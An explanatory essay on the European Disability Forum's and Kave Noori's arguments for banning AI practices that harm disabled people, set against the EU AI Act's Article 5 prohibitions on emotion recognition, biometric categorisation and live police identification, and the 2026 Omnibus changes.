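# Kave Noori and the European Disability Forum on banning AI practices that discriminate against disabled people

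## What EDF asked the EU to ban, and how the AI Act's bans work

The European Disability Forum (EDF) is an independent non-governmental organisation that brings together disabled people's organisations from across Europe and represents about 100 million Europeans with disabilities. In 2021 it asked the European Union to ban a long list of uses of artificial intelligence. The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Article 5 of the Act contains a much shorter list of bans. Kave Noori, EDF's Artificial Intelligence Policy Officer, wrote the guide that explains those bans to disability organisations in the member states.

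EDF made its original demands in November 2021, in its *Position Paper on the European Commission Proposal for Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Noori joined EDF in January 2023, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Kave Noori and Marine Uldry from the European Disability Forum*, so those demands are not his. EDF's Board of Directors repeated most of them in a resolution adopted on 1 April 2023, *EU Artificial intelligence Act for the inclusion of persons with disabilities*. Noori had worked at EDF for three months by then, but the resolution is written in the Board's voice.

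Noori is the named author of *A guide to monitor implementation in your country* (2025), written for EDF's member organisations. The first edition came out in October 2024 and the second, going by the date in Agence Europe's *AI Act* (2025), on 27 October 2025. He also signed the slides of a talk in May 2025 and prepared an EDF briefing in June 2026. EDF publishes the newsletters on AI and disability, and its project page listing them, *Disability Inclusive Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, gives Noori as the contact. In November 2026 EDF held a webinar, *The AI Act in 2026*, to introduce a third edition of the guide. The timetable in the 2025 edition is out of date because the EU amended the Act in summer 2026.

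### The list of bans

The European Commission's 2021 proposal had a few bans in Article 5 and a longer list, Annex III, of "high-risk" uses, which the law would allow under strict duties. EDF went through Annex III and asked the EU to move most of it into Article 5:

- biometric identification and categorisation of people;
- AI that decides who gets access to education;
- AI that decides who gets access to employment;
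- AI that decides access to essential private services, public services and benefits, except systems that prioritise emergency response;
- AI in law enforcement, except to detect deepfakes and to evaluate the reliability of evidence;
- AI in migration, asylum and border control, except to check travel documents and to help authorities examine applications and related complaints.

EDF's 2021 paper identifies the exceptions only by their point numbers in the annex. The Board spelled them out in the footnotes to its 2023 resolution. In both texts, EDF also asked for a ban on emotion recognition, with an exception for research. In 2021, it also wanted remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, banned in public places and online spaces.

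In 2023 the Board named the administration of justice, along with policing and border control, as an area of disproportionate risk to disabled people, but it left courts out of the bans it wanted. The migration exception is also odd, because helping to examine applications is a good part of what an asylum office does. In the same 2021 paper, EDF warned that disabled asylum seekers already face extra dangers and that the annex would let AI assess whether a person poses a "health risk". EDF did not explain the exception where it made the demand.

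The final Act classes most of what EDF wanted banned as high-risk instead. Schools may use AI to decide admissions and grade exams, employers to hire and fire, banks to score borrowers, and welfare offices to assess claims, provided that they and their suppliers meet the Act's duties for high-risk systems. Most uses in policing and migration are also treated this way. Article 5 does ban some of what EDF opposed, including emotion recognition at work and in education, certain kinds of biometric categorisation, and predictions that someone will commit a crime when they are based only on personality or personal traits. EDF had objected in 2021 that the draft allowed police to predict crime by profiling, so the ban on such predictions gave it part of what it wanted. The Commission's proposal already banned live facial recognition by police in public, but with exceptions so wide that EDF did not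 regard it as a real ban, and the final Act still has exceptions.

### Correcting a system or banning its use

EDF bases its argument on the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (CRPD), which obliges the EU and all its member states to protect disabled people from discrimination. That obligation alone does not justify a ban, because the AI Act's high-risk category is also meant to prevent discrimination. The case for a ban also needs a reason why testing a system and fixing its bias before people use it would not be enough.

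One argument for banning some systems is that they do not work. EDF wrote in 2021 that emotion recognition had no scientific support, and that nobody can infer political views or sexual orientation from a person's body. Because this argument rests on evidence, better technology could in principle overturn it. Until then, it supports a strict accuracy test about as well as a ban.

Another argument for a ban is that correcting discriminatory systems fails in practice. On hiring, EDF pointed to video-interview software such as HireVue and to personality tests, which had already discriminated against disabled candidates. Candidates often don't know that an algorithm assessed them. Citing the AI Now Institute, a US research group, EDF said that a rejected candidate can't show a pattern of bias without results from many candidates, which the employer has but has no reason to share. Outside employment,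 the EU had no comprehensive law against disability discrimination. Under the proposed AI Act, most providers of high-risk systems would check their own compliance, which EDF thought inadequate because those companies had a commercial interest in passing.

Adding more training data, the usual technical fix, can also backfire. In the 2023 interview with the European AI & Society Fund, Noori and his colleague Marine Uldry described a test of models for self-driving cars that involved Jutta Treviranus, a Canadian professor who works on inclusive design. Treviranus has a friend who crosses the road by pulling her wheelchair backwards. In the simulation, a model failed to recognise the friend as a pedestrian and ran her over. After training on more traffic data, it ran her over with even greater certainty. Presumably a person who moves unlike almost everyone else looks more like noise as the data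 grows. The anecdote is second-hand, and neither Noori nor Uldry offered it as a case for bans, but it counts against the assumption that more data will fix such failures.

In a short passage on bias, Noori writes that some uses of AI are wrong even when developers have removed the bias and the system assesses a disabled person accurately. He doesn't say there which uses he means. The 2021 paper comes closest to giving examples. In it, EDF argued that even correct emotion recognition would be intrusive and would leave people exposed to authorities and companies. The same objection applies to systems that identify people by their movements or keystrokes, since these can reveal a disability that someone has chosen not to disclose, and greater accuracy makes this worse.

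Only this last argument requires a ban, and it doesn't apply to everything on EDF's list. EDF mostly cited discrimination and weak enforcement when it asked for AI to be kept out of hiring, education and benefits. Those are serious problems, but someone who thinks regulators can solve them has no reason to accept a ban.

The European Commission takes roughly this view. Its policy page, *AI Act*, argues that most AI systems pose little or no risk and can help with many social problems, so the heavy rules should fall on the uses that can do serious damage. A blanket ban on AI in public services would remove useful tools along with harmful ones. EDF partly concedes this in its own exceptions, because it wanted to allow systems that rank emergency calls even though their errors can kill people.

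Noori and EDF's digital-rights allies reply that politicians drew up the risk categories and that these work badly for marginalised groups. Small disadvantages add up. A disabled jobseeker may meet poor accommodation, then biased screening, then a stalled career, and end up out of work even though none of these looks like a grave risk on its own. Disability also combines with race, gender or age in ways that checking each factor separately will miss. This criticism of the categories seems right, but it supports improving them as much as it supports banning more practices.

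### How the Act sorts uses

The Act has four levels. Article 5 bans practices that pose an unacceptable risk. High-risk uses are legal, but providers (who develop a system or put it on the market) and deployers (who use it) have duties that include bias testing, human oversight and, for providers, accessibility. The third level has transparency duties, such as telling users that a chatbot is a machine. Everything else, such as spam filters, faces almost no new rules. The levels can overlap. A chatbot that interviews job applicants, for example, is subject to both the transparency and high-risk duties.

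Noori compares the Act to a product safety law because it sets limits on uses that another law already allows. Listing a use as high-risk therefore does not authorise it. A police force that wants to use facial recognition still needs a legal basis in another law, and a member state can refuse to provide one.

Article 5 covers selling a banned system, putting it into service and using it. It binds public bodies as well as companies. It also applies to providers outside Europe that place their systems on the EU market, under Article 2 in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes do not count as deployers.

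The bans are narrow. Each applies only when a practice meets all of its conditions, though a practice that falls outside a ban may still count as high-risk. In February 2025 the Commission published guidelines on how it interprets Article 5, and Noori revised his guide largely to incorporate them. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the article means. Noori's reading of them is discouraging for disability organisations. He takes them to mean that authorities should apply the bans narrowly and only in the most serious cases, because a breach can draw the Act's highest fines.

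Fines for breaking the bans run up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, compared with €15 million or 3% for breaches of the high-risk rules. Public bodies may face lighter penalties, because each member state decides whether to fine its own authorities at all. This leaves a large gap in the enforcement of bans that concern welfare offices and police forces.

The original bans have applied since 2 February 2025, but for the first six months there were no penalties under the Act for breaking them. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to lay down penalties and appoint market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act. National fines for a banned practice have been legally possible since then, though the EU's legislators acknowledged in 2026 that national authorities had been slow to appear. The Act's general date of application, 2 August 2026,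 brought in further provisions, including the enforcement powers of the Commission's AI Office, as the law firm Cooley sets out.

The AI Act does not cover national security, because the EU has no power to legislate on it. Noori warns that a government can sometimes take a system out of the Act by claiming that its use concerns national security. Article 2(3) excludes only systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an ordinary police tool should not qualify. If the claim holds, neither the bans nor the high-risk duties apply.

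### EDF's verdict on the deal

In March 2024, the European Disability Forum (EDF) said that the agreement the EU institutions had reached fell short of the "gold standard" that civil society had hoped for. It counted one partial victory, the accessibility requirement for high-risk systems. EDF's president, Yannis Vardakastanis, said that the Act addressed human rights "but not as comprehensively as we hoped for".

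Noori put the complaint more sharply a year later in his May 2025 slides, *AI from the perspective of people with disabilities*, where he listed as the Act's first weakness that it is "a product safety law – not a human rights law". In the European Disability Forum's 2026 paper, *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal*, he wrote that the Act treats discrimination as a product defect, much like a fault in a light bulb, and makes market surveillance authorities responsible for it, though they know much less about equality law than about technical compliance.

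The complaint applies more to the high-risk rules than to the bans in Article 5. A banned practice stays banned however well the product works, which is close to the principle Noori defends. But the same authorities enforce both sets of rules, so his worry about expertise also applies to the bans.

### What the AI Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July. It did not change the existing bans, but it postponed the high-risk rules. For stand-alone systems, such as those in recruitment, education, lending and social security, the main duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI inside products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. Legislators postponed the rules because technical standards and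 national authorities were late, and companies would have faced higher costs without them.

As a result, the uses that EDF failed to get banned will go longer without the weaker protection they got instead. Noori's briefing makes this point about the decisions on jobs, benefits and education that AI is already shaping. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly, and suppliers can keep selling new units of the same model. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The bans in Article 5 have no such grace period, so the difference between a ban and a high-risk label has grown.

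The Act already let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, including data on health and disability, to find and correct bias. The Omnibus extends this to deployers and to systems at every risk level. The processing must be strictly necessary, other data (such as synthetic or anonymised data) must be inadequate, and the organisation must delete the sensitive data afterwards. Noori objects in the briefing that organisations will largely judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions, and that disabled people's data will be used without their consent and without paying them. Equality bodies can also no longer use the Act to get documents directly from companies and agencies that supply or use high-risk AI, and must now ask the market surveillance authority to obtain them.

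The Omnibus also added a ban to Article 5, which has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. It also covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material, except where national law provides a defence, for instance for criminal investigations. A provider breaks the ban if the system's purpose is to produce such material, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system to produce such material. Someone who makes such an image privately at home is not a deployer, so their conduct is left to criminal law.

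EDF's unsigned June 2026 article, *6 ways the AI Omnibus weakens protections for persons with disabilities*, welcomed this ban but objected that a substantial new prohibition had been added through a package the EU presented as simplification, without the consultation and careful drafting it deserved. In the recitals, the legislators defend this by saying that "nudification" apps had spread so fast that the need was urgent, and that the Act requires regular review of Article 5 anyway. That review is also the obvious way to pursue the bans that EDF did not get in 2024, none of which the Omnibus added.

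## Emotion recognition

Emotion recognition software infers what a person feels or intends from biometric data, such as their face, voice or way of moving. In 2021 the European Disability Forum (EDF) asked the EU to prohibit it for both public authorities and private companies. The formal demand had one exception, for "certain well-specified research purposes", and only if the people studied gave informed consent and could object. In the paragraph before it, EDF also accepted use by individuals as assistive technology, under the same safeguards. The formal demand left out this second exception, so copying only that demand into the Act would have banned the assistive uses that EDF wanted to keep.

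EDF objects that the science behind emotion recognition is unsound and that even accurate recognition would be intrusive. The first objection is overstated but mostly right.

### What a face shows

EDF's source was *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), in which the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed research on the common view that each basic emotion has its own facial expression, such as a scowl for anger or a smile for happiness. They found that people in the same emotional state often move their faces differently, and that the same movement can accompany several emotions or none. They also found that researchers had not sufficiently studied how culture and situation change what a face expresses.

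EDF went further than its source. Barrett and colleagues also wrote that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. A face therefore carries some information, but too little for an employer or a police officer to know what a particular person feels, which is what the software is supposed to reveal. The review was about faces, and EDF offered no separate evidence on voices or posture. Still, EU legislators accepted the core of the criticism. Recital 44 of the Act, which Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (2025) quotes, lists limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, almost exactly the review's terms.

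### Grammar on the face

In his May 2025 slides, Noori claimed more specifically that emotion recognition software "interprets sign language grammar as aggression". Signers use their faces for grammar. In American Sign Language, furrowed brows mark a question with "who", "what" or "why", and raised brows with a slight head tilt can mark an "if" clause. Mouth shape can work as an adverb, so the sign for "write" can mean writing carelessly with one shape and writing at a normal pace with another. A hearing person who doesn't sign may take the furrowed brows for anger.

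Noori's guide cites a 2018 conference paper by Irene Rogan Shaffer. Her Boston University master's thesis of the same year, *A study of facial expression recognition technologies on deaf adults* (Shaffer, 2018), gives detailed results on the same subject. Shaffer photographed five Deaf signers, five hearing adults who had learned to sign from their Deaf parents, and five hearing people who did not sign. Everyone posed six emotions, and the ten signers also posed six grammatical expressions. She ran 750 of the photos through six commercial services, including Microsoft's and Affectiva's, and recorded which of six emotions each service rated most likely.

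Adding up her results across the six services gives these labels for the grammatical expressions:

| Label | Deaf signers (572 readings) | Hearing signers (718 readings) |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 124 (22%) | 192 (27%) |
| Disgust | 101 (18%) | 131 (18%) |
| Fear | 44 (8%) | 98 (14%) |
| Sadness | 142 (25%) | 174 (24%) |
| Happiness | 157 (27%) | 90 (13%) |
| Surprise | 4 (1%) | 33 (5%) |

Shaffer concluded that the services consistently mistook grammatical expressions for negative emotion. For the Deaf signers, 72% of the labels were negative, but choosing at random would have given 67%, because four of the six available labels are negative. The result is clearer for the hearing signers, at 83%. Shaffer also wrote that anger was the most common label for most of the grammatical expressions, but her summary table doesn't support that. Among Deaf signers, anger was the most common label for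 only one of the six. Noori's claim holds for roughly a fifth to a quarter of the readings, and "aggression" is his word for what the services labelled anger.

The experiment has other weaknesses. The method didn't allow a neutral reading, so it can't show how often a service would have found no emotion. The Deaf participants were 67 years old on average, while the other two groups averaged under 40, which matters if developers had trained the software mostly on younger faces. For the photos, signers also had to hold expressions that normally last only a moment within a sentence. The services were slightly better at naming the real emotions of Deaf signers (44% correct) than those of hearing non-signers (34%), perhaps because signers use their faces more forcefully. But they failed to find a face in a quarter of the Deaf signers' photos, compared with 3% of the non-signers' photos.

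Researchers have since trained software on signers directly. Funakoshi and Zhu (2025), in *Emotion Recognition in Signers*, filmed two deaf actors performing 78 sentences in Japanese Sign Language, each in six emotions and a neutral state. A model trained on people who don't sign got 7% right, worse than guessing among the seven options. Training on British Sign Language footage and adding hand movements raised accuracy to 25%. A version without hand movements improved from 15% to 23% when it used only the last two seconds of each clip, after the signing had mostly stopped. This is good evidence that grammar causes some of the software's errors.

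People recognized emotions much better than the models did. On a sample of 70 clips, one of the signers scored 78 out of 100 at reading the other's emotions, on a measure that balances missed cases against false positives. Someone who did not sign scored 58. On the full set, the best model scored 21, and two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, each scored 11. Those two are now old, and newer models may do better.

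*Emotion Recognition in German Sign Language with Facial Action Units* (Luna-Jiménez, Eing and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging figure. The best model, always tested on a signer it had not been trained on, sorted clips into four broad emotional states with 69% accuracy, compared with 25% for always choosing the most common state. But the clips showed three professional interpreters acting out single signs such as "car" and "yes", and much of the facial grammar that causes trouble, such as the marking of questions and conditions, occurs in sentences. The model also recognised a calm state in only 18% to 41% of cases, depending on the signer, and calm people are presumably the ones a security system must not flag. The gap has therefore narrowed for acted single signs but hardly at all for ordinary conversation.

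The evidence is less direct for autistic people. Trevisan, Hoskyn and Birmingham combined earlier experiments in *Facial Expression Production in Autism* (2018) and found that autistic people show facial expressions less often and for less time than others, and that observers judge those expressions to be less accurate. They did not find that autistic people express emotion less intensely. It seems likely that software trained mostly on non-autistic faces would make similar mistakes, but this is an inference, because the observers in these experiments were human.

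Better training data could eventually fix much of this, but it would not address EDF's other objection. Someone who can hide fear from an official has a little protection, which accurate software would take away. EDF's safeguard, informed consent, also has a weakness that EDF pointed out elsewhere in the same paper. Many people with intellectual or psychosocial disabilities live under guardianship laws that treat them as incapable of consenting, and EU data protection law allows some processing of their data without their consent.

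### From a duty to inform to a partial ban

The Commission's 2021 proposal did not ban emotion recognition. Its main rule was that people must be told when such a system is being used on them, but law enforcement was exempt, as the European Disability Forum (EDF) explained in an article written during the negotiations. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a position that would have banned emotion recognition by employers, schools, police and migration authorities. This was close to what EDF wanted, but shops, for example, could still have used emotion recognition on their customers.

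Article 5(1)(f) of the final Act kept the ban only for workplaces and educational institutions. It prohibits placing on the market, putting into service for this specific purpose, or using systems that infer emotions in these settings, unless the systems are intended for medical or safety reasons. Noori explains the choice of settings by the imbalance of power between employers and workers, and between schools and students. Most other emotion recognition is high-risk, with duties that now start in December 2027.

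The Commission guidelines clarify some borderline cases. The workplace includes recruitment and probation periods, according to HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*, a trade-press report. Inferring from a smile that someone is happy counts as emotion recognition, but detecting the smile alone does not. An employer may not use facial analysis to infer that a worker is sad or disengaged. Pain and fatigue count as physical states, so a system that detects when a truck driver is tired is legal.

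Text analysis also falls outside the ban because the Commission reads Article 5(1)(f) as covering only inferences from biometric data. An employer could therefore use software to estimate morale from staff emails. That should worry disability organisations, since text tools have their own biases. Noori's guide cites a 2021 study by Venkit and Wilson in which a tool gave "My neighbour is a blind person" a clearly negative score of -0.50 and "My neighbour is a tall person" a score of zero.

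The medical and safety exception could have made the ban ineffective, because almost any employer can describe mood tracking as care for its staff. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* prevent this by excluding general monitoring of wellbeing or stress from the exception, along with systems that look for burnout or depression at work. They also limit safety to protecting life and health, which rules out preventing theft or fraud. The guidelines still allow medical uses that assist autistic employees and students or improve access for blind and deaf people. This gives EDF part of the assistive exception it asked for.

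### The angry student

Noori's hardest example is a system that analyses a student's voice and infers that the student is angry and about to become violent. He writes that this is emotion recognition, but that the guidelines don't explicitly say whether a school may use such a system.

The system meets the basic conditions of the ban because a voice is biometric data, anger is an emotion, and the setting is a school. The school could plausibly argue that preventing violence counts as a safety reason, since the Commission defines safety as the protection of life and health. But if that argument always worked, a supplier could sell any anger detector to schools by advertising it as violence prevention. The *Prohibited practices* page of Germany's Bundesnetzagentur says that Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment, so an authority would presumably ask whether this school faces a real danger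 and whether the system reduces it.

Such a system is weakest on the second point. Suppose five students in a school of 1,000 are about to become violent, and the software catches four of them but wrongly flags one in ten of the others. Staff would get four correct warnings and about 100 false ones. These numbers are invented, but any system that looks for rare events has this problem. Students whose disability affects their speech would probably be wrongly flagged more often than others. The school could instead use a less intrusive device that only reports that someone is shouting, and a teacher could go and see what is happening. By the guidelines' reasoning about smiles, such a device does not infer an emotion.

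### Police and borders

Noori's main objection is that the ban still lets police and migration authorities use emotion recognition if another law authorises it. He calls this inconsistent with the ban in workplaces and schools, and blames political compromise. In the guide, he cites Recital 44, the review by Barrett and colleagues, the work on signers, and a 2021 warning about high error rates from the UN Special Rapporteur on the rights of persons with disabilities.

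The objection is strong because the reasons for the existing ban apply even more here. An asylum seeker has less power over a border guard than an employee has over a manager, and a mistake can have far worse consequences than losing a job. Shaffer raised the case of a Deaf person in handcuffs, who can communicate only with the face and head. If an officer already finds those movements threatening, emotion recognition software might reinforce that impression.

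The law classes police use as high-risk, so the system will have to meet accuracy standards and a human will have to oversee it, but this protection is weaker than it sounds. Those duties have not started yet, and when police and migration authorities register their high-risk systems, the entries go into a part of the EU database that the public can't see. Journalists and disability organisations would struggle to find out which systems are in use, let alone test them on signers. Noori advises EDF's members to press their governments for policies against AI lie detectors in migration, which he says governments can adopt even if the Act prevents them from passing a national ban.

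### What a total ban would cost

EDF's original demand went well beyond police and borders, so the general case against blanket bans applies to it too, because it would block some useful tools. Shaffer did not call for a ban. She wanted Deaf and hearing native signers to help build a large database of grammatical expressions, because software that recognized these expressions could let a Deaf person talk to a doctor or speak at a meeting without depending on an interpreter. Funakoshi and Zhu also hope that their work will lead to assistive technology. *Inclusive Emotion Technologies* (2024), from the University of Illinois, studies how deaf and hard of hearing people use emotion data while learning from videos, both when learners report their own feelings and when software infers them.

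EDF's exceptions address much of this. Shaffer's database would be exempt as research. A ban would not cover software that recognises raised eyebrows as the mark of a question, because the software infers no emotion. If the ban used the Commission's definition of emotion, it would not cover systems that detect fatigue or pain either. Learners who report their own feelings don't need emotion recognition.

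The exception for assistive technology works less well in practice. EDF wanted informed consent from the people whose emotions the system reads, and with many assistive tools that person is not the user. A blind man whose glasses tell him that a colleague looks annoyed would need consent from the colleague and from everyone else he meets. An autistic woman with a similar app would have to disclose her autism to get consent, or at least explain why she was asking. EDF also wrote of use "by individuals", which leaves it unclear whether a school could buy such a tool for its pupils. The Act's medical exception is easier to use in that it does not itself require the colleague's consent, though data protection law still applies. But it is also narrower, because the Commission takes therapeutic use to mean certified medical devices, and an ordinary phone app may not be one.

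EDF's demand would have banned uses with no link to disability, such as market research or software that tells a call centre when a customer is getting upset. Accuracy tests could answer the scientific objection, so a ban on these uses has to rest on the claim that reading people's emotions is too intrusive even when they can walk away. EDF made that claim in 2021 but did not argue for it in any detail.

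## Biometric categorisation and identification

If software connected to a camera at a shopping centre's entrance labels a passer-by as a woman of about 40, it categorises her. If it compares her face with a database and returns her name, it identifies her. A passport gate that compares her face with her own passport photo only verifies that she is who she claims to be, which is neither categorisation nor identification. The AI Act restricts categorisation in Article 5(1)(g) and identification in Article 5(1)(h). Both bans are much narrower than what the European Disability Forum (EDF) asked for in 2021.

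### EDF's case against categorisation

EDF wanted the EU to ban all biometric categorisation, whether by public or private bodies, with no exceptions. It doubted the science, because nobody can tell a person's politics or sexual orientation from their body. Its ethical objection relied on the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, which had called such practices "highly controversial". It also thought they conflicted with Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which in principle forbids organisations to process data about people's health, beliefs, ethnic origin or sex life.

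These grounds don't justify all of the demand. The Commission's 2021 definition of categorisation included sorting people by age, sex, hair colour and tattoos, which is hard to call pseudoscience. An advertising screen that guesses a viewer's age also raises milder ethical problems than one that guesses whether he is gay. The conflict with the GDPR is only partial, because Article 9 has exceptions such as explicit consent, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out.

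More surprisingly, EDF's passage on categorisation never discusses disability. The scientific objection would not have helped much against software that detects disability, since some disabilities do show in a face or a walk. Elsewhere in the paper, EDF raised the risk of exposing a disability when it objected to identifying people by their movements or keystrokes. In its passage on data protection, it added that a website can detect a screen reader, the software that reads a page aloud to a blind visitor. An employer who learns of a disability this way might discriminate, and an advertising system might target disabled people or avoid them. EDF therefore had a good argument against software that detects disability, but didn't use it to support its demand on categorisation.

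### The missing trait

The Commission's proposal did not ban biometric categorisation, and García Majado's *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* credits the European Parliament with adding the ban. The European Union's *Article 5* (2024) covers systems that categorise individuals from biometric data to infer their "race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs" or their "sex life or sexual orientation". The list does not include disability or health. The European Union's *Recital 30 AI systems for biometric categorisation* names the same traits, and the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* confirm that the ban covers only these. A company can therefore sell software that infers Down's syndrome from a face or Parkinson's disease from a walk without breaking Article 5(1)(g).

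The omission is striking because the list closely follows Article 9 of the GDPR, which includes health and which EDF had quoted in 2021. Neither Article 5 nor Recital 30 explains the omission. A likely reason is that doctors may want software that detects illness from a patient's voice or gait. But the ban on inferring emotions at work and in education has a medical exception, and legislators could have added one to this ban too.

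A system that infers disability should still count as high-risk, though the duties for high-risk systems have not started yet. The European Union's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* (2024) includes categorisation by "sensitive or protected attributes or characteristics" that the system infers. The Commission links this category to the traits in Article 9 of the GDPR, and information about a disability is normally health information. Disability is also a protected characteristic in EU employment law.

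Until they do, the AI Act's main protection is Article 50, which requires organisations that use biometric categorisation to tell the people exposed to it. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the EU did not postpone this duty, which has applied since 2 August 2026. A notice lets people avoid the camera if they can go elsewhere, but it doesn't help someone who has to enter the building, because they can't avoid showing how they walk.

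Data protection law is the stronger safeguard for now. In a case involving Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that an organisation processes sensitive data whenever its processing allows sensitive information to be revealed. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the European Data Protection Board also considers that inferences about sensitive traits can themselves be sensitive data. A company could not easily avoid these rules by saying it had only measured how someone walks. It would need explicit consent or another exception in Article 9 of the GDPR. EDF cited an earlier case in which a Swedish municipality's use of facial recognition in schools led to the country's first GDPR fine.

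### What falls outside the ban

The Act's definition of biometric categorisation excludes features that are ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons. The Commission's example is a filter on an online marketplace that lets shoppers preview a product on their own face or body. The filter is ancillary because it has no use apart from the sale. Software that guesses users' politics from their photos to send them political adverts isn't excluded, because the guess isn't technically necessary.

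The Commission also excludes sorting people by clothes or accessories, such as scarves and crosses. It doesn't mention mobility aids. But a white cane, like a scarf, is not part of the body, so software that finds blind people by their canes might fall outside the rules on categorisation, including the high-risk ones. The same goes for a website that detects a screen reader. The GDPR would still apply to both.

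Article 5(1)(g) also exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets. A developer may need to label faces by ethnic group, for example, to make sure a recruitment tool doesn't disadvantage one group. Police may sort images of child abuse by age, eye colour or scars to identify victims and link cases. These exemptions change little for disability, which the ban doesn't cover. But they show a problem with EDF's demand for a ban on all categorisation. EDF also wanted disabled people better represented in datasets, and such a ban could have stopped developers from using AI to check whether they were.

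### A shop that flags an unusual walk

A supermarket might buy anti-theft software that tracks how customers move and alerts a guard when someone's walk is unusual. A man with cerebral palsy could then set it off every time he shops.

His walk is biometric data, since the European Commission expressly includes gait, and the software singles him out as an individual. The ancillary exclusion doesn't apply because the shop can sell groceries without the software. But the software doesn't infer his race, beliefs or anything else listed in Article 5(1)(g), so that provision doesn't ban it.

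Whether the system is high-risk may depend on the alert's wording. If the alert reads "possible mobility impairment", the software infers a disability and belongs in Annex III. If it reads "likely to steal", the software infers an intention, which makes it emotion recognition and also high-risk. The Commission discusses a very similar case, a supermarket camera that picks out suspicious customers, and says the ban on emotion recognition doesn't cover it as long as the shop doesn't track employees and has enough safeguards. But if the alert reads only "unusual walk", the supplier can argue that the software infers nothing sensitive and that the shop only has to put up a notice. The legal duties would then be lightest for the vaguest label, even though the guard follows the same man around the shop in all three cases.

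The man's best argument is probably under the GDPR. The alert can reveal his disability whatever its wording, and the shop can't realistically get explicit consent from everyone who walks in.

An employer who installed the same software at a warehouse gate would face stricter rules, because AI that monitors workers' behaviour is high-risk under a separate heading of Annex III. The employer could not avoid those rules by giving the software a vague label.

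### Categorisation in Noori's guide

Noori's 2025 guide does not explain the ban in Article 5(1)(g). Its chapter on prohibited practices covers manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerabilities, social scoring, emotion recognition and live identification, but has no section on biometric categorisation. Noori describes categorisation mainly as a transparency issue, and gives the example of software that determines someone's age, gender and race. In the chapter on high-risk systems, he adds the example of grouping people by "race or health status".

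He is right about health status, but the references to race are misleading. Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that infer an individual's race from biometric data, apart from the exemption for datasets. A disability organisation that relied on the guide might treat such a system as only high-risk, when it could report it as banned. The guide also doesn't tell members that disability is missing from the list, which they would need to know to campaign for its inclusion.

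The guide does contain good evidence of a related problem. The group ETICAS tested an age-estimation algorithm and found that it often failed on people with Down's syndrome. Its estimates were 16 years too low for some and 23 years too high for others. Noori warns that an adult could lose access to a service this way, or a child could receive something unsuitable. Adding disability to Article 5(1)(g) would not prevent this, because the software does not infer disability. Age is not among the traits in Article 9 of the GDPR either, so on the Commission's reading, such software may not even be high-risk. For this problem, disabled people need accuracy testing more than they need further bans.

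### Live identification by the police

EDF's demand on identification was just as broad, covering public and private bodies, offline and online. The European Parliament also proposed banning live identification with no exceptions, but the proposal failed.

Article 5(1)(h) bans only the live use of remote biometric identification for law enforcement in physical places open to the public. Companies may still sell the technology, and a supermarket may use it for its own purposes if it complies with the high-risk rules and the GDPR. Websites, prisons and border crossing points fall outside the ban. García Majado finds this inconsistent, because the Act's recitals warn of constant surveillance and of errors that discriminate, including against disabled people, and both dangers also arise when others besides the police use the technology. The police's power of arrest could justify treating them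 differently from supermarkets, but it doesn't explain why border posts are exempt.

Police may still use live identification where it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- finding missing people, or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding or identifying suspects in serious crimes that the Act lists and that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

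Each use also needs a basis in national law, and police must first assess its effect on fundamental rights. Noori urges EDF's members to campaign for national bans. He gives 2 February 2025 as the deadline for governments to allow live identification, but the Commission says only that use without a national law has been illegal since that date. A government can apparently still pass such a law, so it is not too late to campaign.

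In Recital 33, EU legislators defended the exceptions by arguing that a substantial public interest can outweigh the risks when the law defines the permitted uses narrowly. The Commission gives the example of a kidnapped child whom the kidnapper is moving by car. Police could search live footage for the child's face, within a set area and for a set time, but they could not use the same system to catch a shoplifter. The kidnapping case is persuasive because a match the next day may come too late. EDF's ban would have prevented that search, and EDF doesn't discuss such cases in its passage on identification.

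The exception for missing people affects disabled adults in particular. The Commission accepts that adults have a right to disappear, but it mentions mental illness and being "under curatorship", a form of guardianship, as possible reasons for a search. Some countries also treat the search for a vulnerable person as an administrative matter, in which case the GDPR applies instead of the ban. Such a search may save someone with dementia who is lost in winter, but someone who has deliberately left an institution may not want to be found.

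### Recorded footage and Budapest Pride

Police may also record people first and identify them later. In 2021, EDF warned that police could process CCTV footage from a public square and learn about the disabilities of people in it. Parliament tried to limit such searches to specific serious crimes and to require a court's permission, but this failed too. The final Act treats identification from recorded footage as high-risk, with some additional safeguards. The ban on real-time identification still applies if police wait only a few moments, but not after a significant delay, which the Commission considers to have passed at least once the person has probably left the place.

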